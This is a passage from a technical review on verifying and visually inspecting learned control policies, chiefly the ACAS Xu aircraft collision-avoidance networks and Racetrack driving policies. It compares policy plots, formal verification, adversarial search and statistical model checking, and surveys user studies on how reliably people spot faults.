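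MDPvis exposed several faults in a simulator of forest fires. When users selected the largest fires, they saw that fire never spread east or south. Rectangular patches of felled timber had hidden the odd shape of the smaller fires. A comparison of two policies showed slightly different weather when it should have been identical, because the policy's actions affected how the program drew its random numbers. In a standard test problem about a car in a valley, a fan chart showed no variation between runs because a capitalisation mistake had left the random noise switched off.

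McGregor and colleagues call their evidence from the fire simulator anecdotal. The users were forestry economists who co-wrote the paper and worked alongside the student who had built the tool. Most of these bugs were in simulators rather than policies.

McGregor and colleagues argue that users can concentrate on the states a policy visits instead of examining every state, because a policy tends to stay in one part of the state space. This is sensible for ordinary behaviour but risky for rare failures. If an event happens once in 1,000 runs, a set of 200 runs has an 82% chance of missing it. Filtering also quickly reduces the number of runs. If a user starts with 10,000 runs and selects a tenth of the range of each of three independent, evenly spread variables, only about ten are left.

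Engineers can also use a search or a proof to find faults and then plot the policy around them, as the VerticalCAS team did with its counterexamples. This is more reliable than plotting random slices, which are likely to miss a fault, but the plots show only the policy near faults that somebody had already defined. Some plots are therefore worth reserving for places where no search has found a problem.

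A single counterexample also doesn't show how large the fault is. Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023), in *The #DNN-Verification Problem*, measure this with the *violation rate*, the share of inputs in a property's region that break the property. Their exact method uses a verifier to check whether the region contains any bad inputs, then whether it contains any good ones. If it contains both, the method halves the region and repeats the checks on each half until every piece is entirely good or entirely bad. In a small example with two inputs, 8,951 of 10,201 points broke the property, a violation rate of 87.7%. Exact counting quickly becomes infeasible for larger networks, so Marzari and colleagues also developed a randomised method that gives a lower bound with a known level of confidence, and tested it on ACAS Xu networks.

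The violation rate also puts an upper limit on how many plots an engineer needs. If the property's region is a box, the chance that a random slice through it contains a bad input is at least the violation rate. At a rate of 1%, 300 slices are enough for a 95% chance of passing through the fault, whatever its shape. At one in a million, the same guarantee requires three million slices, and plotting the policy around the counterexample is the only practical way to see the fault.

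## Whether the plot shows the system that flies

Even if an engineer looked at every slice of a table or network, the plots would show only which advisory has the best score in each state. In flight, other software adjusts the scores before the system picks an advisory. A pilot or autopilot then carries it out while both aircraft keep moving. Every plot can look right even if there is a fault at one of these later stages.

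### Matching plots, too many reversals

The clearest recorded example comes from the 2018 compression study. After Julian and colleagues repaired the cliff in the clear-of-conflict scores, they plotted the policies of the table and the small networks again, and the two matched well. But in simulation, the system was 61% more likely to reverse the direction of its advisory with the networks than with the table (a probability of 0.0435 versus 0.0270).

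They traced the problem to *online costs*, fixed adjustments that ACAS Xu makes to the scores in flight so that designers can tune its behaviour. One lowers the scores of "clear of conflict" and of weak turns whenever the previous advisory was a strong turn. This makes the system less likely to end a strong alert too early, which could force it to alert again, perhaps in the other direction.

Whether a cost changes the advisory depends on the *margin*, the gap between the best score and the next best. Training had widened the margins because it put a heavier penalty on errors that narrowed them than on errors that widened them.

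In the following invented example, the previous advisory was a strong left turn, and only two advisories are in contention. Higher scores are better, and the online cost subtracts one point from the weak turn's score.

| | Weak left | Strong left | Advisory issued |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table, before the cost | −2.0 | −2.5 | Weak left |
| Network, before the cost | −1.7 | −3.2 | Weak left |
| Table, after the cost | −3.0 | −2.5 | Strong left |
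| Network, after the cost | −2.7 | −3.2 | Weak left |

Before the cost is applied, the policy plots for the table and the network have the same colour at this point. The cost of 1 exceeds the table's margin of 0.5 but not the network's margin of 1.5, so it changes only the table's advisory.

Julian and colleagues then plotted both policies with the online costs applied, which made the disagreement visible. The table's region of strong turns had grown, while the network's had changed much less. A policy plot could therefore show this fault, but only if it included the online costs. They drew that plot after they had seen the extra reversals in simulation and found the cause. Someone who did not know about the online costs would have had no reason to draw it.

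To fix the problem, they retrained the networks, counting an advisory's score as the best if the table gives that advisory after online costs are applied. In the invented example, training would now favour the strong turn. The reversal probability fell to 0.0314, closing about three-quarters of the gap. The retrained networks also had about 21 fewer NMACs than the table in 10 million encounters, a difference that could be chance.

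The wide margins don't explain every result. Julian and colleagues expected them to also cause more split advisories, in which an alert stops and then resumes, but the networks had a lower probability of these than the table (0.0754 against 0.0969). This may be partly because the networks alerted less often.

### From scores to an advisory

Margins also matter when the intruder's position is uncertain, because the advisory with the best average score across the possible states may not be the best in any of them. In another invented example, the intruder is equally likely to be slightly left or slightly right of straight ahead. A strong right turn scores −1 in the first case and −9 in the second, a strong left turn scores the reverse, and a weak right turn scores −3 in both. Each strong turn averages −5, so the system orders the weak turn, even though a raw policy plot shows a strong turn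 at both points.

When there are several intruders, the system combines the scores for each by taking the worst case or adding them up. In a single example, Julian and colleagues simulated ten aircraft using the networks this way, and none came within 5,564 feet of another.

Boniol and colleagues compressed the ACAS Xu tables into binary decision diagrams, which represent a decision as a series of yes-or-no tests and store repeated patterns only once. The diagrams store advisories but not scores. Each table shrank from 944 megabytes to less than 3, and every stored state kept exactly the same advisory, so the diagrams contain the same information as a complete set of policy plots on the table's grid. But without scores to combine, they cannot apply online costs, average over uncertain states, or directly handle encounters with several intruders.

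A raw plot also leaves out the pilot's delay and the messages that aircraft exchange to coordinate their manoeuvres, both of which contributed to failures found by stress testing. It doesn't show what happens after the conflict ends, either. In *Analyzing the Closed-Loop Performance of Detect-And-Avoid Systems*, Romani de Oliveira, Matsumoto and colleagues (2023) simulated four aircraft flying to their destinations in 122,416 traffic configurations. With an avoidance algorithm called DAIDALUS, at least one aircraft failed to arrive within 1,000 seconds in 1.6% of configurations. Each aircraft decided independently how to return to its course, which could create a new conflict. Some repeatedly went through the same manoeuvres, even though every advisory in such a cycle might look sensible on a plot.

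Giving the aircraft a fixed order of priority eliminated these timeouts with DAIDALUS. With ACAS sXu, it cut them from 0.16% to 0.002% of configurations, but the share of configurations in which two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other rose from 4% to 20%. Romani de Oliveira and colleagues suspect that the added priorities conflicted with those already built into ACAS sXu.

### Working backwards from a collision

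*Closed-loop verification* analyses the controller and the aircraft together over time. One approach is to calculate everywhere the aircraft could go from a set of starting states. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* applies this to the ACAS Xu networks, with both aircraft at the same altitude and at fixed speeds of 700 and 600 feet per second. The intruder first appears 8,000 feet away. After about 12 days of computing, the method had proved 90.3% of the starting states safe.

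The other 9.7% may still be safe, because the calculated sets are larger than the real ones. Safety was hardest to prove when the intruder approached from the front left or front right, where coverage was about 75%. Head-on encounters, which an engineer would probably plot first, were easier.

Bak and Tran worked in the opposite direction, using a method called *backward reachability*. They started with every final state in which two aircraft are within 500 feet of each other at the same altitude. They divided these states into about 1.27 million small sets by relative position, heading, the two speeds, the last advisory, and whether the aircraft had been at the same altitude throughout.

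For each set, the program calculates where the aircraft were one second earlier. If the last advisory was a strong right turn, for example, the aircraft's heading was three degrees further left. The program then checks whether the controller would have issued that advisory from there. The choice of network depends on the advisory before that, so the program tries all five possibilities. If no network issues the strong right turn, the program drops this history as impossible. Otherwise, it keeps the states where a network issues the turn and goes back another second.

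If a history reaches a point where the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart, beyond the networks' range, the program has found a complete path from a valid starting state to an NMAC. If the program rules out every history before that point, no such path exists.

Each set of states is infinite, so Bak and Tran round positions, headings and speeds to a grid before passing them to a network. This leaves a finite number of inputs to check, but a proof covers only the rounded system. When the program finds a near mid-air collision, they replay the encounter without rounding. If it doesn't recur, they make the grid finer and search again.

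### Collisions under ideal conditions

Bak and Tran assumed perfect sensors, immediate and exact turns, and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed. They hoped to prove the networks safe under these favourable conditions, but the program usually found a genuine NMAC in less than a minute. They describe four NMACs in detail.

| Own speed (ft/s) | Intruder's speed (ft/s) | What happened |
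|---|---|---|
| 140 | 1,113 | The aircraft turned right as soon as the intruder came into range, but not out of its way |
| 114 | 1,100 | The aircraft was already clear of the intruder's path and turned back into it |
| 964 | 1,198 | The aircraft lost their vertical separation while one's own was still turning right |
| 111 | 390 | The advisory switched from weak left to strong right a few seconds before the NMAC |

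The second case is the most troubling because the system caused the NMAC. Given the published starting values, the aircraft would have passed about 4,250 feet from the intruder if it had flown straight. Instead, the system's advisories kept it turning right for almost a minute.

Bak and Tran suggest that a longer range might fix the first case by letting the system turn earlier. But the direction of the turn was also a problem. Even without a longer range, a steady weak left turn starting when the actual right turn did would have left about 2,700 feet between the aircraft, given the same starting values and model of motion.

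The intruders in the first three cases fly at about the speed of sound at sea level or faster, which is within the networks' stated limit of 1,200 feet per second but unusual in civil traffic. The fourth case is harder to dismiss because the two aircraft fly at only about 66 and 231 knots. The advisory changes just as the intruder passes directly behind the aircraft, where its bearing jumps from −180 to 180 degrees. These are the same direction but opposite ends of the network's input range. Bak and Tran think this jump probably caused the NMAC.

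A policy plot could have given a clue in this case. On a map centred on the aircraft, the two ends of the bearing range meet along a line directly behind it, and a sudden change of colour there would be suspicious. An engineer would still need to choose a slice with the right heading and speeds to see it.

Random simulation also found some of the NMACs. Under the same assumptions, 1.5 million encounters produced an average of 17 when both aircraft started at the same altitude and 0.07 when they started at different altitudes. In 150 million same-altitude encounters, no NMAC involved an own speed above 453 feet per second, whereas backward reachability found one at 882. The simulations drew speeds and directions evenly from the whole permitted range, so these counts are weak evidence of how often such NMACs would happen in real traffic.

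Bak and Tran proved that the rounded system is safe over a narrower range of speeds, when one's own aircraft flies at between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second. The proof took about 32 minutes. The system is unsafe between 950 and 1,000 feet per second.

These tests also omit the system's online costs and take advisories straight from the networks. In the first NMAC, the network twice issued a strong right turn and weakened it a second later. The online cost on weak turns was meant to discourage this behaviour, so the full system might have avoided some of these NMACs, or had different ones.

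### Bounding the probability of a collision

A yes-or-no verdict becomes less useful once pilots and intruders can behave unpredictably, because some sequence of accelerations will nearly always cause a near mid-air collision (NMAC). *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (Katz, Julian and colleagues, 2021) instead calculated an upper limit on the probability of an NMAC for the VerticalCAS networks, dividing the states into small boxes, or cells.

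A verification program first finds every advisory that a network could give anywhere in a cell. The calculation then proceeds backwards from the NMAC, much like the calculation for plots coloured by collision risk, but it assumes the worst wherever there is doubt:

P(C) = max over a of Σ pᵢ × max over C′ of P(C′)

Here P(C) is the limit for cell C, a is any advisory possible in that cell, and pᵢ is the probability of the i-th combination of accelerations by the two aircraft. C′ is any cell that this combination could lead to. If a cell lies on the boundary between two advisories whose limits are 0.02 and 0.05, the limit for the whole cell is 0.05.

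Large cells make these assumptions far too pessimistic. In a test with the intruder's descent rate fixed, the first limit was 1, which is no guarantee. Katz and colleagues then split the cells where the possible outcomes differed most, and the limit fell to 0.0268.

The full calculation took about ten days. With 40 seconds left before loss of horizontal separation, the probability of an NMAC is below 0.0605 from any state in the model, and below 0.0473 if both aircraft are flying level. These limits apply to the worst starting state, so they are not comparable with the NMAC probabilities of around 1.5 in 10,000 from the compression study, which are averages over many encounters. The model is also fairly demanding, because the aircraft responds to each advisory a second late and accelerates in the wrong direction 20% of the time, while the intruder accelerates at random and doesn't try to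 avoid the aircraft.

Katz and colleagues plotted the limits for individual slices, and each colour in these plots applies to a whole cell rather than a single point. Early in the project, the method exposed an error in the bounds used to generate the network policy. They thought this error would otherwise have been easy to overlook.

### Later proofs, and the original tables

Closed-loop proofs have since become more general. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, start with a set of permitted decisions already proved safe for an unlimited time, such as the one for ACAS X. They then check that a network always stays within the set. If it does, the existing proof also covers the network, so checking single decisions is enough to guarantee safety for the whole encounter. For the vertical networks, they proved safety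 without a time limit in some scenarios and mapped all the regions with counterexamples in others. Their method also handles curved boundaries, which Reluplex could not.

The horizontal networks remain hard to verify. Sheikhi and Bak (2023), in *Closed-Loop ACAS Xu Neural Network Verification*, proposed eight test problems of increasing difficulty and judged the last, which covers the full range of positions, headings and speeds, to be beyond the tools of the time. Bak and Tran had already found NMACs in this range, so the remaining task is to establish which parts of it are safe. This is harder if the intruder can turn. In simulations over the full range, the NMAC rate was 0.0008% with an intruder that flew straight and between 0.04 and 0.06% with one that turned steadily. Some of those NMACs may have been unavoidable.

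Bak and Tran did not test the original ACAS Xu tables, so we don't know whether the tables would fail in the same encounters. There is evidence for both possibilities. Boniol and colleagues checked the tables against the ten properties from the Reluplex study and found that four of them failed for at least one previous advisory, so compression cannot be the source of every unexpected advisory. But the tables satisfy the property that one network broke after a weak left turn. These checks cover only single decisions, and breaking a property does not necessarily lead to an NMAC.

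Katz and colleagues did compare the closed loops of the table and the networks for VerticalCAS. The table's estimated NMAC probabilities were only slightly lower than the limits for the networks, which suggests that most of the risk in that model did not come from compression. But VerticalCAS is a much simpler system than ACAS Xu. Backward reachability should also work on the ACAS Xu tables, since it only requires looking up the advisory for each rounded state, and ACAS Xu already rounds each state to the nearest table entry.

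## Who decides what counts as a fault, and how reliable human inspectors are

Verification, search programs and visual inspection all depend on how well people judge. A verifier can find only violations of a property someone has written, and a search program needs someone to define failure. People then decide which of the results matter. These choices can make a large difference. When Jeannin and colleagues switched from safe to safeable regions, the number of failures in the same ACAS X table fell by a factor of at least 17. Inspectors of policy plots need no written property, but they rely on judgement throughout.

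*No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of methods for checking robot policies, explains that developers keep people involved because human verdicts can apply to any task and come closest to what the designers wanted. But they are expensive, so developers use them to train cheaper automatic checkers, which may then repeat the human errors.

### Errors that experts set aside

In *DeepSafe*, Gopinath, Katz and colleagues (2017) searched one of the 45 small ACAS Xu networks for *adversarial examples*, inputs that get the wrong advisory although very similar inputs get the right one. A change of advisory between neighbouring states isn't a fault in itself, because there has to be a boundary between one advisory and the next. The team therefore needed regions where the advisory should stay the same.

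To find them, the team took 2,662,704 states with known advisories, grouped nearby states together, and kept splitting any group with more than one advisory until every group had only one. This left 7,100 groups with at least two states. To keep away from the edges, the team shrank each group's radius to the average distance of its states from the centre, then ran Reluplex on the 40 densest groups. Reluplex can't handle round regions, so it searched a diamond-shaped part of each, which in five dimensions covers only about 5% of the round region's volume.

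Reluplex proved that the network gave the expected advisory throughout the searched part of 18 regions. It found adversarial examples in six others, and in at least 12 it ran out of time checking some or all of the possible wrong advisories.

The team then consulted the networks' developers, who added the condition that a valid example should have the same relative heading and speeds as nearby states that the network handles correctly. This leaves only range and bearing free to vary, so the developers were in effect asking for errors that would appear on an ordinary policy plot. With this condition, no examples remained in two of the six regions. In the other four, the errors included a strong left turn in place of a strong right turn, and a strong right turn in place of "clear of conflict".

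The experts agreed that these were valid adversarial examples, but called them "small-range or border cases" that were not interesting or crucial enough, and described ACAS Xu as a fairly robust system. In *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components*, Păsăreanu, Gopinath and Yu (2018) later wrote of adversarial examples "of interest" that the developers had validated, but their account of the ACAS Xu experiments leaves out the experts' reservation.

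There are good arguments for setting such cases aside. Near a boundary, the second-best advisory is usually nearly as good as the best. Even a strong left turn in place of a strong right turn may be harmless if the intruder is straight ahead and either turn would avoid it. A small fault also affects few encounters. Suppose a patch of wrong advisories is 100 feet deep and the aircraft are closing at 500 feet per second. If the system chooses an advisory once a second, only about one in five encounters that cross the patch will have a decision inside it, and the next decision will be made outside it. Retraining the network to remove the patch could create a worse fault elsewhere. Julian and colleagues used a similar argument about boundary counterexamples in VerticalCAS.

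But Gopinath and colleagues had chosen dense groups and shrunk them to avoid legitimate boundaries. If the remaining errors were boundary cases, either the method had failed to avoid the boundaries or the network had put one in the wrong place, which can be a real fault. The team also didn't report how large the faulty patches were or any simulation of an aircraft entering one. Marzari and colleagues' violation rate would have provided the size measurement.

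A wrong advisory can also persist after the aircraft leaves the patch that caused it. Because reversals carry a penalty, a single mistaken left turn may commit the aircraft to turning left. One of the near mid-air collisions (NMACs) that Bak and Tran found probably came from the jump in bearing directly behind the aircraft, which might have looked like a minor flaw on a plot. The errors in the four regions may still have been safe, but the label "border case" is not enough to show it.

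The people who made this judgement weren't independent either. Gopinath and colleagues had consulted the networks' developers, and the test was partly meant to examine the experts' belief that the system was robust. The known advisories had a similar weakness. According to Păsăreanu and colleagues, they came from running the network itself and verifying its outputs, but the paper doesn't explain how 2.7 million outputs were verified. If the network was wrong throughout a region and nobody noticed, the method would have labelled the region safe. Gopinath and colleagues acknowledge that this can happen when the known advisories don't represent the region well.

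A safer way to dismiss a counterexample is to restate an expert's reason as a property that other people can test by computer. If the expert thinks that either turn would avoid the intruder, engineers can simulate both turns from every state in the patch, or check whether both are safeable.

### Checking a written property

Somebody still has to judge whether a written property captures what people want. Engineers often assume they can do this by reading it. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) looked at 25 papers that described temporal logic specifications as easy for humans to interpret, and found that none had tested this on anyone but their own authors.

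They then ran a test with 62 adults, 13 of whom were familiar with formal methods. Each participant saw 30 cases from a pool of 60. Each case paired a map for a game of capture the flag with a specification that limited how the blue team could move. The specifications were in signal temporal logic, a notation for conditions that must hold over time, such as staying away from an opponent for the next 20 steps. Any opponents stood still. Participants had to decide whether every plan that met the specification would win the game. If not, they had to say whether no plan could meet it or whether it allowed blue to lose. They earned more money for more correct answers.

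Participants were right 45% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Guessing evenly among the three answers would give 33%. But half of the specifications in the pool were valid, so a participant who always answered "valid" would have scored about 50%.

Participants tended to approve specifications, so they did well on valid ones but were wrong more often than right when a specification allowed blue to lose. Siu and colleagues suspect that many people looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it. Scores correlated weakly with knowledge of formal methods (0.28), and the 13 participants familiar with formal methods were highly confident whether they were right or wrong. Translating the formulas into English or a decision tree made no significant difference, although people preferred the English.

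Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) tried to improve on this in a follow-up, also titled *STL*, with 55 participants and only two possible answers, valid and invalid. Some participants had to draw example routes before answering, either three winning routes for "valid" or one losing route for "invalid". One group also got feedback on whether its routes met the specification. Accuracy was 62% for people who drew no routes, 66% for those who drew routes without feedback, and 67% for those who drew routes with feedback. These differences were not significant. Drawing routes roughly doubled the time people spent. These figures exclude eight participants who gave up.

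The bias towards approval is less certain than the low accuracy, because it did not reappear clearly in the follow-up, where accuracy on valid and invalid specifications did not differ significantly. But the routes participants drew suggest a related mistake. For invalid specifications, the routes that accompanied wrong answers met the specification more often than those that accompanied right answers. People could draw correct examples of winning and still overlook a way to lose. One participant instead did an adversarial search by hand, imagining that the robot wanted to be caught and checking whether the specification would allow it.

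These results are a problem for formal verification if the people who approve a property misunderstand it. The problem is probably smaller for ACAS Xu than the results suggest, because many of its properties are just a range for each input and a forbidden advisory, with no conditions over time. Engineers can also spend weeks on a property and ask colleagues to review it. Siu and colleagues decline to predict how people would perform in real validation work.

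The experiments are weaker evidence about policy plots than about formulas, because readers have to work out a formula's consequences, whereas a plot displays some of them. But in both cases people have to judge whether a system is acceptable everywhere after considering only part of what it can do. Approving a policy after seeing one sensible slice is much the same mistake as approving a specification after finding one winning plan.

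### Judging a policy from examples

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies through Counterfactual Trajectories* (Frost, Watkins and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment that is closer to inspection because the participants watched a policy act. The researchers trained an agent to reach a goal in a maze of four connected rooms, always starting from the same room. It learned to do this well but usually failed when it started in one particular other room. Online workers watched ten videos of the agent and then answered ten questions about its behaviour from new starting positions.

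One group saw random runs from the familiar room. Another saw runs from that room containing the states where the agent most clearly preferred one action. The third saw runs in which a separate program moved the agent to an unfamiliar place before the agent took over. One task asked participants to pick out the agent's real behaviour from three videos, and the other asked them to predict whether the agent would succeed.

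| Videos shown | Picked the real behaviour (guessing: 33%) | Predicted success or failure (guessing: 50%) |
|---|---|---|
| Random runs | 4% | 63% |
| Runs with the clearest preferences | 15% | 64% |
| Runs from unfamiliar places | 36% | 69% |

In the first task, people who saw only the familiar room did far worse than chance. One of the two wrong videos came from an agent that always succeeded, and people probably chose it because they had seen the agent they were judging succeed and expected that to continue. Frost and colleagues don't report which wrong video people chose, but they noticed that many participants assumed an agent that did well in one situation would do well everywhere. Seeing the unfamiliar runs corrected this impression but raised accuracy only to about chance.

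In the second task, the groups did not differ significantly. Each agent could succeed from only one of the four rooms. If the questions covered the rooms equally, someone who always predicted failure would have scored 75%, more than any group did.

The samples were small, with ten people per group in the first task and 17 to 21 in the second, and participants did not have to be experts. An aviation engineer would not assume that a policy that handles head-on encounters also handles an intruder from behind. But the engineer may not know which unfamiliar situations to look at, and the experiment suggests that more plots of familiar ones could increase confidence without improving understanding.

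Users' confidence is also a problem in the evaluation of PolicyExplainer, a visual tool introduced in *Why?* by Mishra, Soni and colleagues. The tool displays a policy's states, actions and expected rewards, and answers questions about why the agent chose an action, why it didn't choose another, and when it takes a given action. Ten computer science students with little or no experience of reinforcement learning compared it with a tool that gave the answers as text. They rated PolicyExplainer higher for understanding and trust, and found that it took less effort. Its lowest rating for understanding was above the text tool's highest. Several participants gave up on some of the text explanations.

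The students also explored a robot that could carry two boxes but always delivered them one at a time, because the researchers had trained it to be cautious. All ten found this example the most interesting and said the tool helped them understand it. Three HIV researchers tried the tool on a policy that recommended drugs. They also found the tool easy to use and interpreted its explanations correctly.

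This is good evidence that people like visual explanations and can read them. But Mishra and colleagues did not count the faults people found with each tool, or test whether trust fell when a policy was bad. A tool that made people trust every policy more would get the same high trust ratings, and would be dangerous in safety work. Hurley and colleagues cite a 2023 review of explainable AI research, in which people often performed very poorly even when they reported more understanding and trust.

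*ACTER* (2024) tested explanations that showed how different earlier actions would have changed the outcome. In a study of 60 people recruited online, these explanations did not help non-experts diagnose or correct an agent's failures. The researchers left open whether experts would benefit.

### Rare faults and unexpected ones

In most good policies, nearly all the plots an inspector sees will have no fault, and people are more likely to miss a target when targets are rare. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change* (Cox, 2026) traces it to work by Wolfe and colleagues in 2005. When targets are rare, people typically stop searching sooner and demand more evidence before they report one, so they also raise fewer false alarms.

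The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports on a game in which players searched for 78 kinds of illegal item. They spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

Some faults in a policy would be just as rare. The fault spanning a tenth of the heading and speed ranges, for example, appears in one random slice in 1,000. Inspectors who noticed it every time it appeared would need about 3,000 random slices for a 95% chance of finding it. If they noticed it only 27% of the time, they would need about 11,000. If they used 1,000 evenly spaced slices and only one crossed the fault, their chance of finding it would be 27%.

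These numbers are probably too pessimistic for policy plots. A patch of the wrong colour in a plain area should be easier to see than an item in a cluttered picture, and engineers, unlike players of a game, don't have to hurry. *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007) found that many misses in laboratory tests happened because people answered too quickly, and that people caught many of these mistakes when they could correct their last answer. An engineer can always go back to a plot, but this helps only if they saw the fault or suspect something was wrong.

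Developers could measure how often their inspectors miss faults by planting known faults among the plots and counting how many the inspectors find. In laboratory searches, feedback on planted targets can also reduce misses, although the benefit seems to depend on planting the right kind of target. An inspector who practises on stray patches may not get better at noticing a misplaced boundary.

People can miss a conspicuous pattern when they are concentrating on something else. In *A hypothesis is a liability*, Yanai and Lercher (2020) gave students an invented dataset with the body mass index and daily steps of 1,786 people. Plotting one against the other produced a picture of a gorilla. Some students were asked to test three specific hypotheses and say what else they could conclude, while the others were asked only what they could conclude. Of the 19 students with hypotheses, 14 missed the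 gorilla, compared with 5 of the 14 without.

Yanai and Lercher describe students without a hypothesis as almost five times more likely to find the gorilla, but that figure is a ratio of odds. Their probability of finding it was about 2.4 times as high (64% against 26%). The evidence is also modest. Bayesian Spectacles' *Redefine Statistical Significance XIX* reanalysed the results and found them about six times more likely if having a hypothesis makes people miss the gorilla than if it has no effect. Someone who had thought the two possibilities equally likely should now be about 86% sure of the effect. The factor falls to three if the analysis also allows that a hypothesis might help people find the gorilla.

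Many of the students with hypotheses never drew the plot, because they could answer their questions without it, so the experiment does not show a failure to see what was in the plot. It supports inspection, because an engineer with a list of properties could similarly verify every one of them without ever looking at the policy.

In *Jurassic Mark*, Boger, Most and Franconeri tested whether people notice a shape in a plot they are looking at. Of the viewers looking for patterns among the blue points of a scatterplot, 93% missed a dinosaur made of green points. An engineer checking the edges of the "climb" region could similarly overlook something odd in the "descend" region, even though both are visible.

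Expertise doesn't remove this kind of blindness. The Medical Republic's *Actually, you probably would see that gorilla* recounts a 2013 study in which 20 of 24 radiologists missed a small gorilla researchers had hidden in a CT scan. A gorilla has no medical meaning, though, and a radiologist who ignores one may still be good at finding disease. A strange patch in a policy plot is much closer to what the engineer is looking for. The risk of missing a fault is greater when it isn't on the engineer's checklist, and those are the faults inspection is supposed to be best at finding. A second person looking at the plots without a checklist might help.

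### No common test

None of these experiments tested aviation experts on policy plots, although researchers have run user studies with driving policies. None of the aircraft studies gave inspectors, a verifier and a search program the same policy with known faults and counted what each found. The comparison between the three methods therefore relies on separate studies that used different policies and defined faults differently. The number of faults each method found can't show which is better, because a verifier's counterexample is often a single bad decision, while a near mid-air collision (NMAC) is the outcome of a whole encounter.

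Run 13 of ACAS Xa comes closest to a common test, because both Jeannin and colleagues and Lee and colleagues examined it. But nobody published a list of which methods found which faults, and there is no record of what inspectors saw in plots of the same run.

A proper trial would need a policy in which a separate team had planted faults of various sizes. Each method would get the same number of working hours, and the organisers would count false alarms as well as faults found. They would also need some policies without faults, because an inspector who rejected every policy would otherwise get a perfect score.

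The choice of faults could still decide the result. Faults that violate a property the verifier can check would favour verification, and faults that develop over a whole encounter would favour adversarial search. Inspectors would have their best chance with behaviour that nobody had thought to forbid, such as the early combined manoeuvres that Cone and colleagues noticed. These faults are the hardest to plant fairly, because the organisers would have to think of them first.

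## Driving policies: inspection, model checking and search compared

User studies of how well people find faults in pictures of driving policies have mostly used Racetrack, a pen-and-paper game that became a standard test problem for planning programs. A car must get from a start line to a goal line on a grid without hitting a wall. Its state has four variables, two for position and two for velocity. At each step the policy changes each part of the velocity by −1, 0 or +1, which gives nine possible actions, and the car moves by its new velocity. The road is slippery, so an action sometimes fails (typically 20% of the time) and the car keeps its old velocity.

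A car moving right at three cells per step can stop within three cells (2 + 1) if it brakes at every step. If the first attempt to brake fails, it needs six.

### A policy that fits in one picture

Four variables are few enough to draw in one plot. *Glyph-Based Visual Analysis of Q-Learning Based Action Policy Ensembles on Racetrack*, by Groß, Klauck and colleagues, presents a tool that draws a small symbol, or glyph, for each velocity in each free cell of the map. The glyph's place within the cell indicates the velocity, so one cell can hold an 11-by-11 grid of glyphs, and no variable has to be held fixed. The neural network that drives the car also takes the car's distances from the walls and the goal as input, but on a given map these follow from the car's position and don't need to be drawn separately.

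The largest of the three test maps has 606 free cells and 73,326 states. The tool took 3.2 seconds to compute the decisions of ten policies in every state. Inspecting those decisions by eye takes longer, because a 1,920 by 1,080 screen has only about 28 pixels per state. Users can zoom in or select a few velocities at a time.

Groß and colleagues trained the networks by Q-learning. For each action, the network estimates the Q-value, which is the total reward to expect from taking that action and following the policy afterwards, with later rewards counting for less. The policy picks the action with the highest Q-value. The tool has three kinds of glyph:

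| Glyph | Appearance | What it encodes |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen Action | A coloured raindrop pointing in the direction of acceleration, or a black circle for no change | The action the policy picks |
| Directional Aggregation | A raindrop that is longer when the preference is clearer | The sum of the nine accelerations, each weighted by its Q-value |
| Q-Glyph | A ring with eight spikes around it, pointing outwards for positive values and inwards for negative ones | All nine Q-values |

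Chosen Action glyphs produce an ordinary policy plot. Q-Glyphs also show how close each decision was, which the ACAS Xu plots did not show when training had widened the margins between scores. Directional Aggregation can mislead because opposite actions cancel out. If accelerating left and accelerating right are both good and nothing else is, the glyph looks the same as one for a state where all nine actions are equally good.

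Groß and colleagues tested the tool on 20 people who already knew about neural networks and this type of planning problem. The participants answered 84% of multiple-choice questions about weak or dangerous regions correctly. In a task about regions where a policy had got worse with more training, they identified 80% of the given examples correctly, and 95% of their answers were right when they looked for such regions themselves. The 95% figure doesn't measure how many regions they missed. The study also had no comparison group, so it shows that people can read the glyphs but not that the glyphs work better than something simpler.

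The researchers also found several faults when they used the tool themselves. On one map, a policy from 70% of the way through training steered towards the goal from places where the final policy stood still. On another, two training runs that differed only in their random starting values produced different policies. One drove to the goal line it had found first, even when others were closer. The other generally headed for the nearest goal line but stood still in some positions.

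Policy plots are particularly useful for finding states where the car gets stuck. If the car is stationary and the policy picks no acceleration, the next state is identical to the current one, so a single glyph is enough to prove that the car will never move again. Most crashes result from several decisions and some bad luck, so they can't be identified from one glyph.

### Estimating the chance of a crash

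*Statistical model checking* estimates the probability of an outcome by running the policy many times. In *Analyzing neural network behavior through deep statistical model checking*, Gros, Hermanns and colleagues (2022) placed a stationary car in each cell of a Racetrack map, let the network drive, counted how often it crashed or reached the goal, and coloured the cell by the result. This also colours a plot by consequence, but uses sampled runs instead of an exact calculation.

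They required each estimate to be within one percentage point of the true value with 95% confidence. A standard formula for the number of runs is

n = ln(2/δ) / 2ε²

where ε is the permitted error and δ is the permitted chance of exceeding it. With ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, this gives about 18,400 runs per cell, although fewer are enough when nearly all runs end the same way. One percentage point is a coarse measure of safety. A cell with a crash probability of 0.5% could look perfectly safe, yet that is about 29 times the rate of near mid-air collisions (NMACs) in simulations of the late ACAS X prototype.

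The faults were large enough to see on these maps. On one track, average reward rose slightly between 70,000 and 90,000 training runs, but the probability of reaching the goal from an area near the start fell below 25%. On a ring-shaped track, a network that had always started from the starting line learned only the bottom route, because it happened to find that route first. It could not drive on the top part at all. Neither fault was visible in the learning curve, the graph of average reward that engineers normally watch during training.

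Gros, Hermanns and colleagues also tested a network on a road where actions failed 50% of the time instead of 20%. The network often failed to reach the goal, but even an optimal policy would sometimes fail there. They therefore computed the best achievable probability of reaching the goal from each cell. The network matched it only near the goal line, so elsewhere most of the shortfall was due to the network rather than the road.

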